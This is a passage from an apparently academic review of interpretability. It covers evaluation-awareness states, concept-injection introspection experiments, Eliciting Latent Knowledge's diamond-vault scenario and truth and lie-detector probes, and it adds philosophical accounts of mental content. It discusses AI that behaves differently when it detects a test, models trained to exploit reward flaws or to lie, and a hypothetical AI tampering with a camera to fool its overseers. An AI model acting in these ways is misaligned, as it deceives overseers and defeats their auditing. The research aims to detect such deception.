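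They concluded that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, but not how strongly the model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld think the results show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. A state that represented how artificial the prompt was, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same direction.

One rewritten prompt shows the problem. The original was a chemistry question with a list of measurements and four lettered options. In the new version, a user says they have just made a compound in the lab and want help identifying it. This change makes the prompt less likely to be a test and also less artificial, so a state that represents either property should become less active.

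The two interpretations differ on which activations are mistakes. This is the same disjunction problem as in the case of the fox at dusk. Suppose a student pastes an old exam question into a chat and the state becomes active. The model is wrong if the state represents "I am being tested", because the student is an ordinary user who wants help, but it is right if the state represents "this prompt is artificial".

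In the steering result, the verbalizer may just have described the topic that the researchers added. The result looks more specific because the vector came from a prompt about testing, not from an artificial-looking one, but that prompt differed from the one it was paired with both in topic and in what it would lead a model to believe. The two flagged coding transcripts suggest that topic matters, since both were conversations about designing evaluations.

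The difference matters to an auditor who suppresses the state to see how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. If the state only tracks artificiality, the model might still detect the test in some other way, and its good behaviour would be falsely reassuring.

For several other findings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better independent checks. When a rigged calculator returned 492, Opus 4.6 ignored it and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions indicated that the model was using an answer it had worked out earlier. The researchers then traced which features had influenced the output, and the results matched the descriptions. They also tested NLAs on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents using an NLA could find the cause of the model's odd behaviour without seeing its training data.

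In that last case the researchers knew the answer because someone had planted it. Šekrst and Geld point out that an ordinary model has no planted answer, so the advice to confirm an NLA's descriptions by other means is hardest to follow for hidden aims and beliefs, which auditors most want to find.

### Asking the model itself

It would be simpler to ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs partly because the model might work out an answer only after hearing the question, or might not answer honestly. A more basic doubt is whether a model's reports depend on its internal states at all, since it may just be imitating the many people who describe their thoughts in its training text.

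*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by putting a known state into the model. For each of 50 words, such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector for one word to them, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

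A vector for bread should push a model towards saying "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model report an injected thought. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. If the model had already mentioned the concept, it might have inferred the injection from its own output.

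Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. With no injection, Anthropic's publicly released versions of Claude gave no false positives in 100 trials. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. Some failures were odd, such as when the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean remained calm.

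Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend, by an internal route, on the state it describes. He also requires the model to have represented being in that state before reporting it, but says he did not show this directly. He warns that the rest of what a model writes about an injected thought, such as how it feels, may be invented.

Later experiments suggest that noticing an injection and identifying its content are different abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models gave no false positives in 30 and 50 control trials, but they often detected an injection and named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also describes evidence that the two abilities rely on separate mechanisms.

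The gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it is especially large in *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection for 61 per cent of concept vectors and 9 per cent of random vectors, and gave no false alarms when nothing was injected. But it named the right concept in 3.3 per cent of trials. When the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts, it produced the right word 8.7 per cent of the time. Asking this model about its thoughts therefore revealed less about the concept than letting the vector influence its next word.

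Models may be detecting only that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) discusses work in which models reproduced Lindsey's result but could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input. It also found signs of detection in the middle layers of an open model. These signs weakened before the output, so success rates based on what models write may underestimate how much they detect. But even better detection of unusual states would not show what those states are about.

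Researchers count a model's answer as correct when it names the concept they used to label the vector. Lindsey called one vector "bread" because he had obtained it from a prompt containing that word. The vector might represent bread, the word "bread" or a request for information about bread, and the answer "bread" would count as correct in each case.

### From the words to the referent

Suppose an NLA describes the Paris state as "the French capital". A reader who concludes that the state is about Paris takes two steps, from the state to the phrase and from the phrase to the city. The history of the phrase may establish that it refers to Paris, but the state need not refer to the same thing.

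The first step requires the phrase to be true of the state. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between a report caused by a state and a report about that state. The round trip through the reconstructor shows that the activation helped to cause the description, but so did the verbalizer's prompt, the summaries it was trained on and the penalty on its style. The phrase "the French capital" would earn the same reward whether the state referred to the city or marked the passage as text about the city, provided that the reconstructor produced the same vector from it.

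More precise wording would not solve the problem by itself. A verbalizer could learn to write "the city itself, not text about the city", but researchers would then need to check that it wrote this only for states that refer to cities. That check would require some states whose referents they already knew. Injected concepts can't provide them, because their labels come from the prompts that produced them.

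Even a perfectly faithful description would not settle what it refers to. If developers trained NLAs in the same way for the identical models on Earth and Twin Earth, the NLAs would also be identical, and both verbalizers would write "Paris". Each description might be correct, but a reader would need to know the word's history to tell which city it meant.

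## Tests that separate rival interpretations: truth, belief and what people would say

A state that seems to represent "I am being tested" might only track how artificial a prompt is, because tests are usually artificial. Researchers have worked longer on a similar problem with states that distinguish true statements from false ones in a language model. Such a state might track truth, or it might track whether most people believe the statement, whether a character in the text believes it, or how often people write it. Anyone building a lie detector would have to know which, because a detector that tracked popular opinion would fail to flag a model that repeated popular mistakes.

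### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after various sequences of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI would have to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so information about it should be somewhere in the AI's activations.

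"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after its actions. People could add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the AI's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Training might produce a direct translator, which finds the AI's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. It might instead produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

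In the training cases people can tell what happened, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs the reporter. If people mislabelled one training case in a hundred, the simulator would have the lower loss, because it would match every label and the translator only 99 per cent. The diamond affects the human verdict only through the camera, so choosing between the two reporters is an instance of the distality problem.

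The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example with changes in the AI's internal state. This reward should disadvantage a simulator that ignores that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities that fit the video. Its answers would then depend causally on the AI's state without revealing where the diamond is.

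### Truth probes up to 2024

Labels written by people record what people think, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth-tracking state without labels. They describe their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
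2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all "Yes" texts from the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and choose the probe that minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

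The probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

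That may only look like a state that tracks truth even when the model is about to say something false. Burns and colleagues noted that examples with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because of the prompt's unusual format and not because the wrong answers misled it.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* reports that both methods failed to generalise in basic ways on LLaMA 30b. For instance, probes trained on affirmative statements did not work on statements containing "not". A state that tracked truth should respond to "Chicago is not in Spain" as it does to any other true statement, so these probes were detecting something narrower than truth.

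Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency alone cannot identify truth. For the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", a probe that tracked the truth would give p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. If most people thought Sydney was the capital, a probe that tracked popular belief would give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so each probe has a loss of zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this holds for any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

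[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The proof shows that a perfect score is possible for every property, but not that training will find a probe for an irrelevant property. The experiments tested whether it would, using text in which something other than truth was prominent.

In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, not whether the review was positive or negative.

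Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that even this does not show that the probes had found a state about Alice's opinion. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, so a state that tracked whether the two words matched would give the same results. A further experiment avoids this problem by leaving Alice's answer for the final passage out of the prompt. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for passages about companies because she dislikes capitalism. For those passages, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic. The probes might still have tracked whichever answer was likely to come next in the text.

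Farquhar and colleagues question the hope that a model has only a few states that behave like truth, which would let researchers find and examine them all. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from states that represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these would be about as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption behind that hope. CCS subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference between the two texts, then assumes that the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge.

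Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to labelled statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). According to Williams and colleagues, they built new datasets to address the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann had found. The datasets covered topics such as city locations and the meanings of Spanish words, with negated versions of both. Their simplest probe used a direction v, which, like a steering vector, is a difference between average activations, in this case those for true and false statements.

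The negated statements helped rule out the possibility that v tracks how probable a statement is as text. After "Chicago is not in", a language model gives "the United States" a higher probability than "Spain". False negated statements therefore tend to be more probable than true ones, so a state that tracked probability would misclassify them.

Marks and Tegmark then asked a model to label statements as true or false. Adding v to its activations while it processed a false statement made it more likely to answer "TRUE", and subtracting v while it processed a true one made that answer less likely. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, which meets Harding's requirement that the system use the information. But we would expect the same result if v marked statements that people generally accept, or statements to which the right response in this task was "TRUE".

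"True" might also mean true according to the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put supporting or contradicting sentences before a statement and measured how the probes' outputs for it changed. A passage of fiction should affect a state that represents what follows from the text, but not one that represents truth in the real world.

### What researchers have found since 2025

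Later work explains the trouble with "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues had divided the difference between true and false statements into two directions. Leaving out the parts that do not depend on truth, a statement's activation is roughly

h = τ·g + τ·s·p

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g marks truth in general. The direction p marks truth in affirmative statements but falsehood in negated ones.

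*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction accounts for. At the seventh layer of a model, p, which reverses sign for negated statements, accounted for about 0.38, and g, which does not, accounted for about 0.10. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and researchers train a probe only on affirmative statements, so that it points along g + p. A true affirmative statement would then score 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48, but a true negated one would score 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, and the probe would classify it as false. By the middle layers, g accounted for more of the variation than p. A probe can therefore fail in an early layer even though the model has a more general state for truth in later layers.

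*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models. In those models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. These results rule out many narrow rival interpretations, but the paper concedes that the probes may not measure truth. A probe that tracked popular belief would pass most of the same tests, because people who believe two statements usually believe their conjunction.

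Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from what a character believes. They had models play historical figures and collected claims that are false today but that the figure would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. They compared these with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. If the state tracked the character's beliefs, playing Darwin should make the aether claim score like a true one.

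The researchers scaled the probe so that the average falsehood scored 0 and the average truth scored 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character made it play the part convincingly, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, still below the midpoint. Truths that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. When the researchers wrote one of these false beliefs into the model's reply and then challenged the claim, the model maintained it 14 per cent of the time, and often retracted it without dropping the character.

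These are good reasons to reject the idea that the state tracks what the character believes. They are also evidence against the idea that it tracks how likely a claim is in the conversation, since a model playing Darwin is much more likely to assert that the aether exists. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it tracks how often a claim occurs in the training text, because role-play does not change that frequency. However, the character's beliefs scored close to the matched claims that the character would have rejected, which is some evidence against frequency if old theories appear in text more often than falsehoods that nobody believed. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

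Other kinds of training had larger effects.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stood by the false claim when challenged | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts from a written description of the character's outlook and also trains the model on self-descriptions in character. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training, here on bad medical advice. The rise of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them.

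The natural interpretation of the last row is that the model's beliefs partly changed. Another is that the state's content changed, and it now tracks, say, what a malicious speaker would assert. The truth direction had moved by about 55 degrees, so the researchers trained a new probe on the altered model. The new probe might have found a different property, but the original probe showed at least as large a rise. The model also reasoned from the claims, which favours a change in belief, though a model that consistently imitated a malicious speaker would do the same.

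*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes a similar comparison using what it calls a model's default belief, the answer the model gives consistently across five samples when acting as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The study tests whether nine probes still recover that answer when the model plays a persona who contradicts it.

The study leaves out every question the assistant gets wrong, because it is meant to find knowledge the model clearly has. As a result, the truth and the default belief agree on every question in the test, and a probe could pass by tracking either. This matters for a lie detector, because a model that sincerely gives a wrong answer is not lying. Including some questions the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate the truth from the default belief.

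A detector may also track whatever made the model lie. *Did You Lie?* reports that detectors work better on more capable models when the prompt tells the model to lie. When the researchers trained models to lie, every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse. The detectors may have relied partly on traces of the instruction, which a model trained to lie doesn't need. The training might also have changed the states the detectors used.

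### The method, and what it can't rule out

In the better experiments, researchers list the contents a state might have, find inputs on which those contents predict different activations, and check which prediction is right. The table applies this procedure to a model role-playing as Darwin, with four candidates for what its "truth" state tracks.

| Statement | It is true | People today widely believe it | Darwin believed it | It is common in text |
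|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light waves travel through an aether | No | No | Yes | No |
| DNA carries genetic information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humans evolved from chimpanzees | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chicago is not in Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No two columns are the same, so these four statements would be enough to tell the candidates apart if the state were always accurate. It probably isn't, so researchers need to compare averages over many statements of each kind.

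Researchers should then run the same comparison on the state's effects. They could add the direction while the model reads the claim about the aether, then ask whether light travels through an aether and whether most people today think so. The first answer should change more if the state represents truth, and the second should change more if it represents popular belief. A further question, such as how light crosses empty space, would test whether the model reasons from the claim or has only become more inclined to say "true".

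Experiments of this kind have ruled out many interpretations. We can be fairly confident that the best truth directions do not simply mark affirmative sentences, probable strings of words or the opinions of the character a model is playing, all of which were serious possibilities in 2023.

The method can't eliminate a candidate that nobody has thought of. Farquhar and colleagues noticed in their own experiment that their probes might only have matched two words, a possibility that is easy to miss. Another candidate for the table is "what a good encyclopedia says", which would have the same entries as the first column. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to find errors in the encyclopedia.

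Researchers can't separate some candidates using the inputs they have. One is "what the researchers themselves believe", the human simulator again, which they can't separate from truth because they can't knowingly include a true statement that they think is false. As an indirect test, they can train a probe on labels from people who share a known misconception and check whether the probe copies it. If it gives the right answer instead, that would be encouraging, but it would not show what the same kind of probe does where everyone is wrong. Researchers could also keep a copy of a model and wait until somebody settles a question that was open when they trained it. That would help with a few questions, and only after they are settled.

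Waiting would not help at all with the contrast between the city of Paris and text about the city.

### Letting the best interpretation decide

If two interpretations fit every possible test, there may or may not be a further fact about which is right. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers' assumptions about meaning, often unstated, determine which evidence they count as relevant. Some philosophers assume that a state's meaning is whatever the best overall interpretation of the system assigns to it.

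In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows which sentences the speakers of an unfamiliar language accept, and in what circumstances, but not what the sentences mean. The interpreter has to work out the speakers' beliefs and meanings together. Davidson thought this was possible only if the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity.

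David Lewis set a similar problem in a 1974 paper with the same title, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis's version of charity is different, because the interpreter should give Karl the beliefs that are reasonable for someone with his experience, even if they are false, and his actions should make sense in light of his beliefs and desires.

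Suppose a model has read many times that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and its "truth" state is active on that claim. We could say that the model falsely believes that Sydney is the capital, or that the state correctly records what most texts say. If charity meant making as many beliefs true as possible, we would always choose the second interpretation, and the model could hardly ever be wrong, which is the disjunction problem again. Davidson could reply that charity applies to a whole pattern of beliefs, not to single states. Lewis can answer more directly that anyone who had read the same texts would reasonably make the same mistake. The model's behavior can then help us choose between the interpretations. If someone asks it to book a flight to the capital and it chooses Sydney, a false belief about the capital explains the choice better than a true belief about texts.

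Davidson expected some ambiguity to remain and did not think it was a problem. Two interpretations that fit all the evidence would describe the same pattern, he thought, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings record the same temperature in different numbers. Lewis wrote that if anyone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but really different solutions, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. So if nothing in a model's behaviour, training or surroundings separates "true" from "what a good encyclopedia says", Davidson would say there is no fact about which one the state represents, and Lewis would look for another constraint.

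David Chalmers applies this tradition to neural networks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to find a model's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that the diamond is safe or wanting it to be, as well as its active concepts. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of the important attitudes. Like Lewis, he starts with facts about a system and asks what it believes and wants, but he includes its internal algorithms among those facts.

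Those extra facts should reduce the ambiguity, because two interpretations that fit the same behaviour may fit different algorithms. For example, the direct translator uses the AI's information about the diamond, while the human simulator works only from the video. But the adder ran the same algorithm when it counted apples for a greengrocer as when it counted coins for a museum, even though the content of its states differed. For cases like that, thought logging needs a theory of what gives states their content. Chalmers considers several, but his programme doesn't depend on any one of them.

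Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann took a more practical approach in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which proposes four standards for calling a state a belief:

- accuracy, which means that the state is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer
- coherence, which means that it respects logical relations, such as those between a statement and its negation
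- uniformity, which means that it works in the same way across different subjects
- use, which means that the model relies on it when it acts.

A state can meet each of the four criteria to some degree, and Williams and colleagues quote their view that the better it does, the more helpful it is to think of the state as belief-like. A state that tracks Alice's opinions would do badly on accuracy, and the early-layer direction that reverses for "not" would do badly on coherence. A state that tracks informed opinion would do well on all four. On this approach, we could reasonably treat that state as a belief and still not know whether it is about the world or about what experts say.

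### Content as the explainer's tool

Frances Egan goes further in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), where she argues that the essential part of a computational explanation is the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Ordinary contents such as "edge" or "dog" belong to what she calls a gloss, which theorists add to connect the computation with the ability they want to explain. Which gloss is appropriate depends partly on their purposes.

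On Egan's view, the remaining ambiguity about a "truth" state is harmless. An engineer building a lie detector might describe the state as representing truth, while a social scientist studying public opinion with the model might describe it as representing what people accept. Neither would be missing a hidden fact. The experiments are still useful, because a gloss can be wrong for its purpose. If the state follows popular belief wherever that differs from the truth, the engineer's description will lead to a detector that classifies popular mistakes as true.

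Egan's view is less satisfying for the owner of the diamond, whose question does not seem to depend on anyone's purposes. If the reporter outputs "the diamond is safe" when a thief has taken it, the owner wants to know whether the AI itself was mistaken. Egan could answer that the state was wrong as a representation of the diamond and right as a representation of the video, and that the owner has good reason to care about the first description. She would not say that the state was really about the diamond.

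Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, also explains talk of representation by what it does for scientists, but he calls his account realist. He thinks describing a mechanism as representing something lets scientists use the structure of a familiar subject to model the mechanism's causes and effects. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations. Researchers describe a pin in a slot on the device as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion, which helps them work out how that part moves. He thinks this description is equally useful whether or not the device represents the moon in a philosophically strict sense.

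A description of this sort is wrong if the pin does not move as the model predicts. Similarly, calling a direction in a network "truth" would be a mistake if the direction did not behave like truth under negation and inference. But where truth and informed opinion have the same structure, either would be an equally good model of what the network does, and Richmond's account gives no further reason to prefer one.
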